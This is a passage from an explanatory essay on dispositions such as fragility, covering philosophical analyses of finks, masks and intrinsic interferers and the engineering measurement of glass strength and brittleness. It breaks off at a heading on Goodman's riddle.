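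"Can break" is too weak a definition of "fragile", since bricks and steel bridges can break too. Vetter therefore adds "easily", which she explains as a proportion. The larger the share of relevant possible cases in which a thing breaks, the more fragile it is, and it counts as fragile if that share is large enough by the standards of the conversation. The share may still be small, because even a delicate champagne glass stands safely on a table or shelf in most possible situations. Vetter says breaking in "a few" cases is enough, whereas Manley and Wasserman often require a majority.

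Some words have no such threshold. If a thing breaks once, it was breakable, though it may not have been fragile. Similarly, one transmission shows that a disease is transmissible.

Vetter explains how someone who wanted to define dispositions by possibility could handle the test cases, though she does not offer this as a solution to finks and masks, and she does not think the conditional view fails because of them. The relevant cases keep the object's constitution fixed and vary its surroundings as much as possible. The wire then conducts in many cases without the machine, and the glass breaks in many cases without packing. The dish is breakable, but it is not fragile if the Hater appears in only a few cases.

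Vetter's method of counting is meant to avoid the problem of infinite sets. She imagines Ann, who loses her temper whenever someone shouts at her but never otherwise, and Betty, who sometimes loses hers when people shout, stare or politely ask her to wait, or when she does not get the dessert she wanted. Even if they get angry in a similar share of cases, Betty seems more irascible because so many different things can make her angry. Vetter therefore proposes using a finite sample of cases that covers the greatest variety of circumstances.

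Such a sample would include processors without fans, so it would help with Kroll's example. But it would still require a choice about how to count circumstances. Tissue paper, foam and bubble wrap could count as three varieties or one, and the choice affects the proportion. Vetter accepts some vagueness here, provided that different reasonable samples agree in the clear cases.

A more specific objection concerns dispositions that clearly have a stimulus, such as John's disposition to sneeze when near flowers. If the manifestation is just sneezing, the definition leaves out the flowers. If it is *sneezing when near flowers*, having the disposition seems to require only that John could become someone who sneezes near flowers, which would also be true of a person who has no allergy but might develop one.

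Vetter replies that "disposed to M when C" is mostly a philosopher's phrase. She searched a 425-million-word collection of American English and found 341 uses of "disposed to". The 226 relevant uses did not confirm any special connection with conditionals. This is good evidence about how the phrase is used, but the objection does not depend on the phrase, because people need to distinguish an allergy to flowers from an allergy to cats even when the sneezing is exactly the same.

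### Fara's habituals

In "Dispositions and Habituals" (2005), Fara compared sentences that ascribe dispositions to habitual sentences, such as "Mary smokes when she drinks". A habitual describes what generally happens and allows exceptions, so this one can be true even if Mary sometimes drinks without smoking. On Fara's account, a glass is disposed to break when struck if it has an intrinsic property in virtue of which it *breaks when struck*, where the italicized words are a habitual.

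This allows for everyday masks. In a passage Kroll quotes, Fara says he is disposed to go to sleep when tired, though street noise sometimes keeps him awake. One noisy night does not make "he goes to sleep when he is tired" false. Similarly, a glass packed for a house move can still be a thing that breaks when struck, and a live wire briefly attached to the machine can still be one that conducts when touched. The dish is not a thing that breaks when struck if the Hater is only visiting.

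The account is less convincing when the interference is permanent. Kroll's processor has fans for its whole working life, so "it overheats when it runs many processes" sounds false, although the processor is disposed to overheat. If the Hater stays permanently, "this dish breaks when struck" starts to sound true, partly because of the dish's microstructure, so requiring an intrinsic property does not clearly exclude the dish.

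Things that never meet the stimulus also raise a question, because habituals normally generalise over actual occasions, and a glass may be fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. One possible reply is that some habituals need no occasions. "This alarm sounds when there is smoke" can be true of a new alarm that has never been exposed to smoke. But the sentence is plausibly true because the alarm is disposed to sound, in which case the habitual depends on the disposition and cannot explain it.

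### Dispositions in causal models

Gebharter and Fischer (2019), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, define dispositions in terms of cause and effect. A causal Bayes net is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and probabilities that show how strong the influences are. It represents the difference between observing something and bringing it about. A falling barometer is a sign of a storm, but pushing its needle down does not make a storm more likely. Bringing something about from outside is called an intervention.

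On their definition, things of a certain type are disposed to M when C if there is an accurate causal model, and some set of circumstances, in which bringing about C by intervention raises the probability of M. If the stimulus has several parts, each must contribute. In symbols, with *k* for the circumstances:

**P(M | do(C, k)) > P(M | do(k))**

"Do" marks what the intervention brings about. Suppose that glasses without internal supports break 90% of the time if someone drops them and 1% of the time otherwise, and that people drop one in ten. The overall probability of breaking is about 10%, and dropping a glass on purpose raises it to 90%. Among glasses with supports, the probability might be 1% whether or not someone drops them. Since dropping makes a difference in *some* circumstances, all these glasses are fragile, including those that supports or packing keep from breaking.

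The definition also gives the result most philosophers would want for the live wire. Touching the wire with a conductor raises the probability of a current when the reverse-cycle machine is off, so the wire has the disposition even while the machine is on. Because the definition uses probabilities, a fragile glass that survives a blow by luck is not a counterexample.

If the model leaves the Hater free to react, striking the styrofoam dish makes it more likely to break, so the dish counts as fragile, contrary to the usual verdict. Gebharter and Fischer accept this and say that the Hater enables the dish's fragility to show rather than mimicking it. They also conclude that the dead wire on the machine's ordinary cycle was conductive all along, and that a bouncy ball is always fragile because it would shatter if frozen.

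Interventionist definitions can exclude some mimics. If someone happens to hit a concrete block with a sledgehammer just as it lands, the block breaks, but dropping it did not cause the breakage. Intervening to drop such blocks would not make them more likely to break, so they are not disposed to break when dropped.

The definition is too permissive because it requires only some increase in probability in one favourable set of circumstances. Suppose the steel bar from the earlier example never breaks unless someone strikes it. Striking it raises the probability of breaking from 0 to 3 in 10,000, so by this definition steel bars are disposed to break when struck. Gebharter and Fischer can still say that glass is *more* fragile, because it is more likely to break when struck. To say that steel is not fragile at all, they would need a probability threshold and a choice of circumstances in which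 to apply it, which brings back the problem of weighting cases.

### What each repair costs

The table shows how each definition classifies the test cases without further adjustments to the stimulus or manifestation.

| Definition | Live wire on reverse cycle | Packed glass | Styrofoam dish | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Disposed to conduct | Not disposed to break | Disposed to break | Masks and mimics need separate treatment, and lucky survivals are counterexamples |
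| Manley and Wasserman | Disposed to conduct | Disposed to break | Not disposed to break | Someone must weight the cases and measure infinite sets of them |
| Vetter, with varied surroundings | Disposed to conduct | Fragile | Breakable but not fragile | Dispositions with a specific stimulus are hard to describe |
| Fara | Disposed to conduct, if the machine is temporary | Disposed to break, if the packing is temporary | Not disposed to break, if the Hater is temporary | Permanent interference and untested things are difficult |
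| Gebharter and Fischer | Disposed to conduct | Disposed to break | Disposed to break | Too many things have too many dispositions |

Kroll thinks this record is a reason to stop defining dispositions by conditionals. He proposes instead that a thing disposed to break when struck is in a state *directed at* the end of breaking when struck, much as a process can have an end that it reaches unless something interrupts it. This avoids weighting cases, but it treats directedness as a basic feature of glasses and wires, which will probably seem mysterious to anyone who already found dispositions mysterious.

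The proportion analysis and Vetter's version of it do best on the test cases because they are based on many situations instead of one. They are also the only definitions here designed around the fact that fragility comes in degrees. But under both, "fragile" has no definite meaning until someone decides which situations count and how much. That is tolerable for comparisons, which often come out the same under different weightings, as with the glass and the steel bar. It is more serious for a statement that something simply is or is not disposed to break, because two people could agree about what the thing would do in every possible case and still disagree about whether the statement is true.

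## Is a disposition settled by what is inside the thing?

A glass wrapped for a move and an unwrapped glass can be exactly alike inside. Most people would call both fragile, which suggests that fragility depends on the glass and not on its surroundings. Lewis made this idea a general principle and relied on it to argue against the simple conditional analysis.

### Exact duplicates

Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* holds that exact duplicates subject to the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. On this view, dispositions are intrinsic except that they also depend on the laws. Lewis included the laws because a perfect copy of a wine glass might, under different laws, bend when struck and spring back into shape.

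Lewis needs the principle because a defender of the simple analysis could otherwise deny that Martin's examples are counterexamples. In one example, a dead wire is attached to a machine that would make it live if a conductor touched it. The defender could say that the wire is already live, since it would conduct if touched by a conductor. But a duplicate wire with no machine attached is clearly dead. If duplicates have the same dispositions, the attached wire is dead too, and the simple analysis wrongly counts it as live.

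Lewis described the sorcerer's glass as a conflict between two plausible ideas and judged the simple analysis the less compelling of the two, but he did not claim to have proved the principle. Choi (2009), in *The Conditional Analysis of dispositions and the intrinsic dispositions thesis*, argued that the principle, properly understood, poses no problem for either the simple analysis or Lewis's reformed one.

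### The key and the lock

Sydney Shoemaker described an apparent counterexample to the principle in 1980. His key is disposed to open his front door. If a locksmith fits a different type of lock, the key no longer opens the door, so it seems to have lost that disposition without any intrinsic change.

One reply is that the key only ever had a disposition to open locks of a certain type, and it keeps that disposition when the locksmith changes the lock. Shoemaker thought that "disposed to open Shoemaker's front door" does not stand for a genuine property of the key. George Molnar thought that it stands for a genuine property, the disposition to open locks of that type.

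Jennifer McKitrick rejected this reply and argued that many ordinary dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that they depend partly on a thing's surroundings. One of her examples is weight, which she defined as the disposition to produce a certain reading on a properly built scale in the object's own gravitational field. An astronaut who weighs 180 pounds on Earth would weigh about 30 on the Moon, even though the astronaut's body is the same. Visibility and vulnerability are two more examples. A statue stops being visible when someone builds a wall around it, and a town becomes less vulnerable to floods when engineers build a barrier out at sea.

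The reply about the key is less convincing here. The astronaut is still disposed to produce a reading of 180 pounds in gravity as strong as Earth's, but that isn't what people mean by weight, because they say astronauts weigh less on the Moon. Similarly, the town is still disposed to flood if the barrier is removed, but the engineers built the barrier to make the town less vulnerable, and it would be strange to say they had failed.

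In *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, Park (2017) argues that all dispositions are intrinsic, partly because this view is simpler and partly because an object seems to have dispositions even in a world that contains nothing else. That intuition is fairly strong for a glass's brittleness but weaker for an object's weight, because such a world has no planet to pull the object onto a scale.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the principle does not hold for all dispositions. It could still hold for fragility and for being live, the dispositions in Lewis's and Martin's examples. Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, explains the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic dispositions. A thing may need the right surroundings to show an intrinsic disposition, but it keeps the disposition without them. Being in certain surroundings is part of what it is to have an extrinsic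 disposition.

Lewis's own definition does not guarantee that duplicates have the same dispositions. It requires a disposition's causal basis to be intrinsic, and the shape of Shoemaker's key is intrinsic. But whether that shape would help to open the door depends on the lock, so the definition implies that the key loses its disposition to open the door when the lock changes.

### Is fragility the same thing as a structure?

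Even if fragility is intrinsic to a glass, it could be the glass's molecular structure or a further property that the glass has because of that structure. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson argued for the second view in 1982. They defined a causal basis as the property, or combination of properties, that together with the stimulus is a "causally operative sufficient condition" for the manifestation. "Sufficient" means that the basis and the blow guarantee the breakage or, for a disposition that involves chance, guarantee the relevant chance of it. "Operative" means that they must also help to cause the result.

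They also argued that every disposition must have a basis. In a world without chance, earlier events and the laws of nature determine whether an object breaks when struck. If it does not break, it is not fragile, and if it does, something must have been sufficient to cause the breakage. Lewis noticed that this argument assumes the simple conditional analysis, since a fink could prevent a fragile object from breaking. He did not think the flaw was serious, because most fragile things do break when struck.

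Fundamental particles are a harder case because experiments suggest that they have no parts. No arrangement of parts could then explain their charge or spin, so some philosophers conclude that these properties are "bare" dispositions with no separate basis. Neil Williams replied that a particle without parts could still have categorical properties as a whole. In his view, physicists describe particles only by their dispositions because their only way to study particles is to bombard them and watch how they react.

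David Armstrong held that when a disposition has a separate structure behind it, the disposition is identical to that structure, its basis. On his view, fragility is by definition whatever property plays a certain causal role, roughly making things break when struck. In a particular glass, a molecular structure plays this role, so fragility is that structure. Armstrong added that a different structure could have played the role, and fragility would then have been that structure.

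Prior, Pargetter and Jackson objected that different things are fragile for different reasons, some because of an irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between their molecules. Fragility cannot be identical to both of these properties, because they are not identical to each other. They also used an argument from Kripke, who held that names such as "fragility" refer to the same thing in every possible world. If fragility were a particular structure, it could not have been a different one, but Armstrong said it could have been. They concluded that fragility is a second-order property, the property of having *some* property that makes a thing break when struck.

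Stephen Mumford accepted that fragility in general is not any one structure, but held that *this glass's* fragility is identical to this glass's structure. Prior had anticipated this view in 1985 and objected that if fragility and the structure are different properties, it is unclear how a glass's instance of one could be its instance of the other. Kripke's argument seems to apply here too, since the same glass could have been fragile because of a different structure. Mumford disagreed but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, said little to support his position.

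### Does fragility explain the breaking?

Molière mocked a philosopher who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to put people to sleep. Saying that a glass broke because it was fragile can sound equally empty. Some philosophers have concluded that dispositions do not cause their manifestations, because the two are connected by meaning.

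This conclusion does not follow. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true because of what the words mean, but a dropped cigarette may still have started the fire. "It broke because it was fragile" can also be informative, since it suggests that an ordinary knock was enough and that similar glasses need careful handling. It does not explain how the glass broke, which requires an account of its structure and how cracks spread through it.

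A more serious argument, from Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, is that if the basis and the blow are enough to cause the breakage, and fragility is not the same as its basis, then fragility plays no part in causing the breakage. This assumes that an event cannot have two sufficient causes at once. Jonathan Schaffer replied that events often do. When a large round rock breaks a window, for example, each half of the rock would have been enough to break it. The comparison is imperfect, because the two halves of a rock are separate objects, whereas a glass is fragile only because it has a suitable structure. But because fragility depends on structure in this way, it is also misleading to treat them as rival causes. Armstrong avoids the problem by identifying fragility with the structure that causes the breakage.

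### When the obstacle is part of the thing

Lewis's sorcerer waits beside the glass, but Handfield imagines him casting his spell in advance. The glass then has the microstructure of an ordinary glass, but also an intrinsic property that would turn it rubbery as soon as someone struck it. This property is an intrinsic interferer, meaning a fink, mask or mimic that is part of the thing itself. Handfield doubts that the enchanted glass is fragile and says it seems to have "a rather odd form of non-fragility".

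Choi agrees, and contrasts fragility with shape. He imagines a triangle whose strange material makes it turn into a rectangle whenever someone starts to count its corners. It is still a triangle until then. Choi and Handfield therefore suggest a new way to separate dispositions from categorical properties, which is that only a categorical property can coexist with an intrinsic fink to it.

Choi proposes that people make these judgements using two tests. They ask whether the thing would show the manifestation if the stimulus occurred, and whether some duplicate under the same laws clearly has the disposition. The glass with the sorcerer beside it fails the first test but passes the second, since an unprotected duplicate is clearly fragile. The enchanted glass fails both, because all its duplicates are enchanted too.

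The duplicate test does not suit extrinsic dispositions, so Handfield offers a broader explanation. When we ascribe a disposition to a thing, we judge its whole internal state, and a fink is by definition outside that state. An internal "fink" gives the thing a different state, which may lack the disposition. For example, a soldier without armour is vulnerable, but he is not vulnerable if a spell would make him grow scales the moment anyone attacked him.

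Handfield considers an object with a built-in jet engine that switches on whenever someone weighs it. Many people would say that the object's weight stays the same and that the engine only makes the scale give a false reading. Handfield answers that weight, in this ordinary sense, may be a categorical property. This reply makes the theory difficult to refute, because any property that survives an intrinsic interferer could be reclassified in the same way.

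Randolph Clarke defends intrinsic interferers with the example of a man who has the muscles of a strong person, but also an intrinsic property that would sap his strength if he touched a heavy object. Clarke thinks the man is strong until he touches one. He still has the muscles that normally make people strong, and an internal fink plays the same causal role as an external one. If an external fink leaves a disposition in place until the stimulus occurs, it is not obvious why an internal one would be different.

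Choi replies that this reasoning leads to absurd results. Aluminium has the kind of microstructure that makes other metals rust, but it quickly forms a skin of aluminium oxide that protects it. By Clarke's reasoning, aluminium is disposed to rust and its skin masks the disposition. (Strictly, rust is iron oxide, so the example works better if "rust" means corroding right through.) Likewise, a healthy bird would be disposed to fall out of the sky, and its ability to fly would mask that disposition.

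Michael Fara tried to exclude such cases by allowing only temporary intrinsic interferers. A rectangular brick could be thought of as a sphere surrounded by extra material that stops it rolling, but that material is permanent, so on his account the brick is not disposed to roll down a hill. Choi answered with a brick that regularly changes between a rectangular and a spherical shape. Its corners are temporary, but it still isn't disposed to roll while it is rectangular.

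### Drunk people and dropped footballs

The dispute matters for theories about people because much of what stops a person from doing something is inside the person. Simon Kittle (2015) notes in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* that Michael Smith's account of the ability to do otherwise and C. B. Martin and John Heil's account of rule-following both depend on intrinsic finks.

Kittle discusses Clarke's memory of a boyhood game of American football in which he broke free of the defenders, ran towards the goal and dropped the ball. Clarke thinks he had the power to score and that his own tendency to drop the ball masked it. Kittle's explanation is that a boy can have both dispositions because each requires its manifestation only some of the time. He might count as disposed to score if he succeeds in 30% of attempts, and as disposed to drop the ball if he does so in 20% of runs. But if a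 bird must fly in at least 90% of the relevant cases to count as disposed to fly, a bird with that disposition falls in at most 10% of them, so it cannot also have a strong disposition to fall in the same circumstances.

Kittle thinks the circumstances matter because they help determine which disposition a speaker means. In another of his examples, a metallurgist finds that a metal rod breaks when dropped in a laboratory colder than −250°C, but not in her kitchen. She can call it "disposed to break when dropped" at work and deny this at home without contradicting herself. Similarly, a bird that is disposed to fly in ordinary air is also disposed to fall in a vacuum.

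Choi answered some of the defenders of intrinsic interferers in *Intrinsic Interferers and the Epistemology of Dispositions* (2017), and replied to Kittle in *Against Intrinsic Interferers* (2017). According to Turyn, Choi's view of the football case is that the boy has a probabilistic disposition to score. He can fail to score without anything masking that disposition, just as a fair coin can land heads without anything masking its disposition to land tails. Turyn accepts this but thinks other cases are different. Alcohol intoxication, for example, is a state inside a person that interferes with some of their capacities. It would be odd to say that a pianist who is too drunk to play has lost the ability and regains it by morning without practising.

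### Tugby's robot

Matthew Tugby (2016), in *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*, gives a more detailed argument for intrinsic finks. He imagines a robot called Batfink that carries enough electrical charge to kill any living being that touches it. Whenever one does, a built-in charge modulator instantly disconnects the battery. Batfink is therefore safe to touch, but Tugby thinks it is still disposed to electrocute people.

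Lauren Ashwell had already pointed out that if Batfink is not disposed to electrocute anyone, its safety device, the modulator, seems unnecessary. Choi and Handfield could answer that Batfink would *gain* the disposition if someone removed the modulator. Tugby then asks what would give it the new disposition. He stipulates that the modulator comes off easily and that nothing else changes, so Batfink gains no new part or charge. The only difference is the modulator's absence, and Tugby argues that an absence cannot give a thing a disposition, because only properties that are actually present can have effects.

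One might say that Batfink does gain a new *total* structure, consisting of its remaining parts and nothing more. Tugby replies that the remaining parts were there before, so the only new element is "nothing more", which is another absence. He concludes that Batfink had the disposition all along. From this he derives a test. A thing has a disposition with an intrinsic fink or mask if:

- it has a part that people would ordinarily think gives it the disposition, and
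- someone could physically remove the interferer without making any other positive change to the thing.

The table shows how Tugby's test applies to Batfink and to Choi's examples.

| Case | Suitable part? | Removable interferer? | Tugby's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batfink electrocuting people | Yes, the charged battery | Yes | Disposed to |
| Aluminium rusting | Arguably, its microstructure | No | Not disposed to |
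| Brick rolling | No | Yes, with a chisel | Not disposed to |
| Bird falling | Yes, its heavy body | Yes, the wings | Disposed to |

Aluminium forms its protective skin by nature, so Tugby thinks the only way to stop it is to turn the aluminium into something else, such as an alloy with different properties. He compares the case to a knife-shaped piece of butter, which could cut wood if it turned to steel but has no power to do so now. The brick example fails because a solid brick does not have a spherical part in the ordinary sense, any more than it has a dog-shaped one, whereas a garden wall does have brick-shaped parts. Tugby rejects Choi's intuition about the bird and says that it is disposed to fall, which is why it has to work so hard to stay up.

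Passing the test is meant to be sufficient for having a disposition, so a thing that fails it may still have the disposition. The test does answer Choi's charge that anyone who accepts intrinsic interferers must also accept that aluminium is disposed to rust.

Chiselling a brick into a ball only removes material, yet the ball is disposed to roll and the brick was not. Removing something can therefore create a new disposition, which is a problem for the argument behind the test. Tugby could say that the ball gains a positive property, roundness, but then it is unclear why Batfink's new total structure should not count as positive too.

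Choi and Handfield could also say that the dangerous disposition belongs to a part of the robot. A processor can be disposed to overheat even though the whole computer, with its fans, is not. Turyn similarly distinguishes a glass from the larger object that includes its bubble wrap. On this view, Batfink without its modulator is disposed to electrocute people, but the whole robot is not. This explains why the modulator is needed, and why removing it creates no new disposition in the remaining parts, which were dangerous all along. The view works less well for the drunk pianist, because a drunk person has no obvious part that is a sober person.

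Both sides can agree about what Batfink would do with and without its modulator, yet disagree about whether "disposed to electrocute" describes the robot as it is now. "Not disposed to electrocute" is the more useful description for a visitor deciding whether to shake the robot's hand, but an engineer about to unscrew the modulator needs to be warned that the robot is disposed to electrocute. A similar question arises about how to describe AI systems that developers have trained to refuse requests the systems could otherwise carry out.

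## How is the brittleness of glass measured?

Philosophers disagree about which knocks and surroundings should count when someone calls a glass fragile. Engineers who design windows answer a narrower question by bending panes of a fixed size at a fixed speed and recording the stress at which each one breaks, which is its strength. Stress is force divided by the area it acts on, usually measured in megapascals (MPa). One megapascal is one newton per square millimetre.

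Materials scientists measure the brittleness of glass separately from its strength, because strength depends on tiny flaws and varies widely even among panes that look identical. Brittleness, the tendency to crack without first permanently changing shape, depends mainly on the material.

### Griffith's cracks

Real glass panes break at stresses far below the roughly 16,000 MPa that the bonds between their atoms should withstand. Kinsella (2018), in *Modelling of Annealed Glass Fracture*, collected some 3,100 tests of ordinary new panes and found strengths from about 20 MPa to over 200 MPa.

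Griffith (1920), in *The Phenomena of Rupture and Flow in Solids*, explained this gap by considering energy. Stretched glass stores energy, as a stretched rubber band does. When a crack grows, the glass on either side of it relaxes and releases some of that energy, but creating new surfaces uses energy up. For a crack of length 2a through a thin plate, the energy released is πσ²a²/E per unit of thickness and the cost of the surfaces is 4aγ. The release grows with the square of the crack's length and the cost only in proportion to it, so beyond a certain length further growth releases more energy than it uses. The crack then runs through the glass. Setting the two rates of increase equal gives the modern form of Griffith's formula:

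**σ = √(2Eγ/πa)**

- σ is the stress at which the glass breaks.
- E is Young's modulus, which measures how stiff the glass is.
- γ is the energy needed to create each unit of new surface area.
- a is half the length of the crack.

Round figures for glass are E = 70 GPa and γ = 1 joule per square metre. With these values, the plate breaks at about 211 MPa if a is 1 micrometre and at about 21 MPa if a is 100 micrometres, roughly the width of a hair.

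Griffith tested the theory by cutting cracks in thin glass bulbs and tubes, heating them to relieve the stresses left by the cutting, and raising the pressure inside until they burst. A bulb with a 4 mm crack burst at a stress of about 6 MPa, and one with a 23 mm crack burst at about 2.5 MPa. The second crack was about six times as long, and the stress was lower by a factor of about 2.4, which is close to the square root of six.

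The measured stresses matched his formula less well than he first thought. His original formula gave values only about 11% above the measured average, but in a note at the end of the paper he acknowledged an error in the energy calculation. With his figures for E and γ, the modern formula gives little more than half the stresses he measured. The square-root rule still holds after this correction.

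Griffith also drew fibres from molten glass. For a few seconds they withstood roughly 1,500 to 6,200 MPa, but within hours most became much weaker. He concluded that ordinary glass contains flaws thousands of molecules long, and guessed that these were groups of aligned molecules. Researchers now usually attribute the weakness to microscopic surface cracks.

### Toughness and the brittleness index

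Engineers now usually combine stress and crack size in a single quantity, the stress intensity factor:

**K = Yσ√(πa)**

Y depends on the shape of the crack. It is 1 for the crack in Griffith's plate and 1.12 for a long, straight surface crack, for which a is the crack's depth. The glass breaks when K reaches a critical value called the glass's fracture toughness. Kinsella gives a typical value of 0.75 MPa√m for window glass, while *A Novel Method for the Non-Destructive Assessment of Strength Degradation* (Veer, Overend and colleagues, 2023) gives a range of 0.55 to 0.7.

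At a toughness of 0.75, the two cracks in the earlier example would break the plate at about 423 and 42 MPa, twice the earlier figures. This toughness corresponds to a γ of about 4 joules per square metre, several times the energy of the new surfaces, so breaking glass evidently uses energy in other ways too.

Lawn and Marshall (1979), in *Hardness, Toughness, and Brittleness*, proposed measuring brittleness by dividing hardness, which is resistance to a permanent dent, by fracture toughness. The measure includes hardness because a brittle material must resist changing shape as well as have low toughness. A material with a high ratio tends to crack before it deforms. If a glass and a steel both have a hardness of 5.5 GPa, but the glass has a toughness of 0.75 MPa√m and the steel 50 MPa√m, the glass's ratio is about 67 times the steel's.

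Pressing a sharp diamond into glass can test both its hardness and its toughness. The diamond leaves a small permanent dent, so even glass deforms a little. A crack grows downwards from the dent as the load rises, and other cracks spread sideways as the load falls. The size of the dent gives the hardness, and the length of the cracks gives an estimate of the toughness. Lawn and Marshall (1984), in *Indentation Fractography*, recommended the method as simple and accurate.

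Other researchers prefer different indices. Quinn and Quinn (1997), in *Indentation brittleness of ceramics*, pointed out that cracking around the dent affects the hardness reading, and proposed a new index. For rocks, Liu (2019) lists many formulas, including hardness divided by toughness, and notes that researchers choose among them for different purposes. Two scientists with the same measurements could therefore rank two rocks differently.

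### Breaking samples

The brittleness index cannot predict the load at which a particular pane will break. That load depends on the pane's worst flaw, judged by both its severity and the stress where it lies. The direct way to find a pane's strength is to break it, so engineers break a sample of panes and use the results to estimate the strength of similar ones.

Veer and colleagues measured the stress at which glass breaks, using new glass and glass that had spent more than 50 years in an office building in The Hague. They laid each square specimen on a metal ring and pressed a smaller ring onto it from above, which stretched the lower face. This method mostly avoids breaks that start at the edges, where cutting may have damaged the glass. Among the larger specimens, 17 pieces of new glass broke at 60 to 116 MPa, and 20 pieces of old glass, tested on the face that had been outdoors, broke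 at 32 to 84 MPa.

Engineers often describe such scatter with a formula named after the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull:

**P = 1 − exp[−(σ/σ₀)^m]**

P is the probability that a specimen breaks at or below the stress σ. The scale σ₀ is the stress by which about 63% of specimens have broken. A higher m means that the specimens vary less in strength. Fitting the formula to the average and spread of the two groups gives m = 6.6 and σ₀ = 93 MPa for the new glass, and m = 4.9 and σ₀ = 66 MPa for the old. The table shows the resulting probabilities of breaking.

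| Stress | New glass | Old glass |
|---|---|---|
| 35 MPa | 0.2% | 4% |
| 50 MPa | 2% | 23% |
| 70 MPa | 14% | 74% |

The formula fits the data only roughly, since seven of the 20 old specimens (35%) broke below 50 MPa, where it gives 23%. The figure of 0.2% is even less certain, because 17 specimens are far too few to observe something that happens once in 500 cases. Kinsella compared the Weibull formula and common alternatives with the collected tests and found that none adequately described breaks starting from the surface of a pane, although the Weibull formula worked fairly well for breaks starting at an edge.

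Strength also depends on the size of the area tested, because a larger area is more likely to contain a serious flaw. The larger rings tested 6.25 times as much surface as the smaller ones. If flaws are spread evenly, the formula implies that the small new specimens should be about 32% stronger than the large ones, and they were 35% stronger. The difference was only about 5% on the outdoor face of the old glass. Veer and colleagues suggest that wind-blown grit and other wear had damaged this face so thoroughly that even a small area contained a serious flaw.

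A new pane of window glass can be stronger on one face than the other. Manufacturers make the glass by floating it on molten tin, and the face that touched the tin later runs over rollers. In the large specimens, this face broke at 87 MPa on average and the other at 135 MPa, so a pane's strength depends on which way it is bent.

Engineers still have to decide how small a chance of breaking is acceptable. *Reuse potential of architectural glass* (Cupać, Datsiou and Louter, 2024) uses 0.8%, following an American standard, while the strengths listed for European products in Saint-Gobain's *The Strength of Glass* (2018) allow 5%. These percentages are values for the "suitable proportion" in Manley and Wasserman's analysis, and they come from a decision about safety rather than from the meaning of "strong".

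### Testing a pane without breaking it

Builders usually need to know about the pane they will install, which a destructive test would ruin. In a proof test, engineers load every item to more than it should meet in use and discard those that break. Survival puts an upper limit on the size of an item's flaws. If a pane with a toughness of 0.75 MPa√m survives a stress of 50 MPa, the stressed area cannot contain a long, straight surface crack that is at right angles to the stress and deeper than about 57 micrometres.

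For the old glass from The Hague, the fitted formula implies that a 50 MPa proof test would break about 23% of the specimens. If the test did not damage the survivors, none of them would break by 35 MPa, compared with 4% of untested specimens. But 66% of them would break by 70 MPa, compared with 74% of untested specimens. Surviving a load is therefore strong evidence that a specimen will withstand smaller loads of the same kind, but only weak evidence that it will withstand larger ones. It provides no evidence about later damage, such as a new scratch.

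Engineers can also look for the flaws directly. Veer and colleagues scanned the outdoor face of the old specimens and marked the large defects before breaking the glass. The break started at a marked defect in 7 of 21 small specimens and 3 of 22 large ones. Flaws are the causal basis of a pane's weakness, but scanning cannot yet reliably identify the flaw where a break will start, though Veer and colleagues expect better software to improve the results.

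### Toughened glass and Prince Rupert's drops

Manufacturers toughen a pane by heating it to about 650°C and chilling its surfaces with blasts of air. The surfaces set first, so when the inside later cools and shrinks, it compresses them and is itself left stretched. A surface crack cannot open until a load has overcome this compression. Saint-Gobain reports that 5% of panes break at a stress of 45 MPa for ordinary float glass and 120 MPa for toughened float glass.

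Toughened glass is less fragile than ordinary glass but still brittle. It breaks without first bending permanently, and once a crack reaches the stretched interior, the whole pane bursts into small cubes.

The squeezed surface resembles the intrinsic masks that Choi and Clarke argue about, because it is part of the pane and stops existing flaws from spreading. Engineers give the pane a higher strength rather than describing it as weak glass with a mask, which fits Choi's view. But a glazier trimming the pane needs to know about the stretched interior, because cutting through the surface would shatter the glass.

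A Prince Rupert's drop is a more extreme example. It forms when molten glass drips into cold water and sets in the shape of a tadpole, with its surface squeezed and its interior stretched. The thick head can survive a hammer blow, but if someone snaps the thin tail, cracks spread rapidly through the drop and turn it to powder. The drop resembles Manley and Wasserman's imagined concrete block with one weak spot, except that the drop's weak spot is easy to hit. Hammer tests on the head alone would make the drop seem sturdy, though people who had to handle it would call it fragile.

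### The same pane at different times

A pane's strength also changes over its life. Cupać and colleagues describe a study of windows that had spent 20 years in a building in Norfolk, England. Their average strength was 70% of that of new glass, but the stress at which 0.8% of them would break was 24% of the figure for new glass. Comparing only the averages would greatly underestimate the loss of safety.

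Loaded glass can weaken even if nothing scratches it. Kinsella reports that in 1946 Baker and Preston found that glass withstood about three times as much stress for a fraction of a second as it did for 24 hours. The effect was smaller in drier surroundings. Wiederhorn, Fett and colleagues explain in *Griffith Cracks at the Nanoscale* (2013) that water reacts with the highly stressed bonds at the tip of a crack. The crack can then grow slowly under a load too small to break the glass at once, until it is long enough to spread rapidly. According to Kinsella, experimenters have seen no such growth below a threshold of 0.25 MPa√m, a third of the fracture toughness.

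Test results therefore depend on how fast the glass is loaded. To correct for this, Kinsella (2018), in *Survey of Experimental Data on the Strength of Annealed Float Glass Panes*, converted each result to the strength expected if the stress had risen by 2 MPa per second. Under that correction, loading a pane ten times more slowly lowers its measured strength by about 13%.

Slow cracking resembles Martin's electro-fink, the machine that changes a wire when a conductor touches it. The load on the glass is the stimulus, and it also lengthens the crack that determines how the glass will respond. A pane might hold a heavy plant pot for an hour and then break under the same pot a month later. An engineer who asks whether the pane would break under that weight therefore has to specify how long the pane will bear it and how damp the room is.

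## What justifies inferring a disposition from observed behaviour?

People learn that wine glasses are fragile by seeing some of them break, and they conclude that the one in their hand would break too. Engineers reason similarly when they break a sample of panes to estimate the strength of the rest. The table lists the steps of the inference.

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Some glasses broke when people struck them. | Observers noticed the glasses that survived as well as those that broke. |
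| Those glasses were fragile. | They broke because of the blow and their own structure, not because of something like the Hater of Styrofoam. |
| This glass is like them in the relevant ways. | Someone knows which similarities matter. |
| So this glass is fragile. | Glasses that nobody has struck resemble those that people have struck. |
| So it would break if someone struck it. | Nothing interferes, such as packing. |

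The assumption about glasses that nobody has struck is the hardest to justify.

### Goodman's riddle

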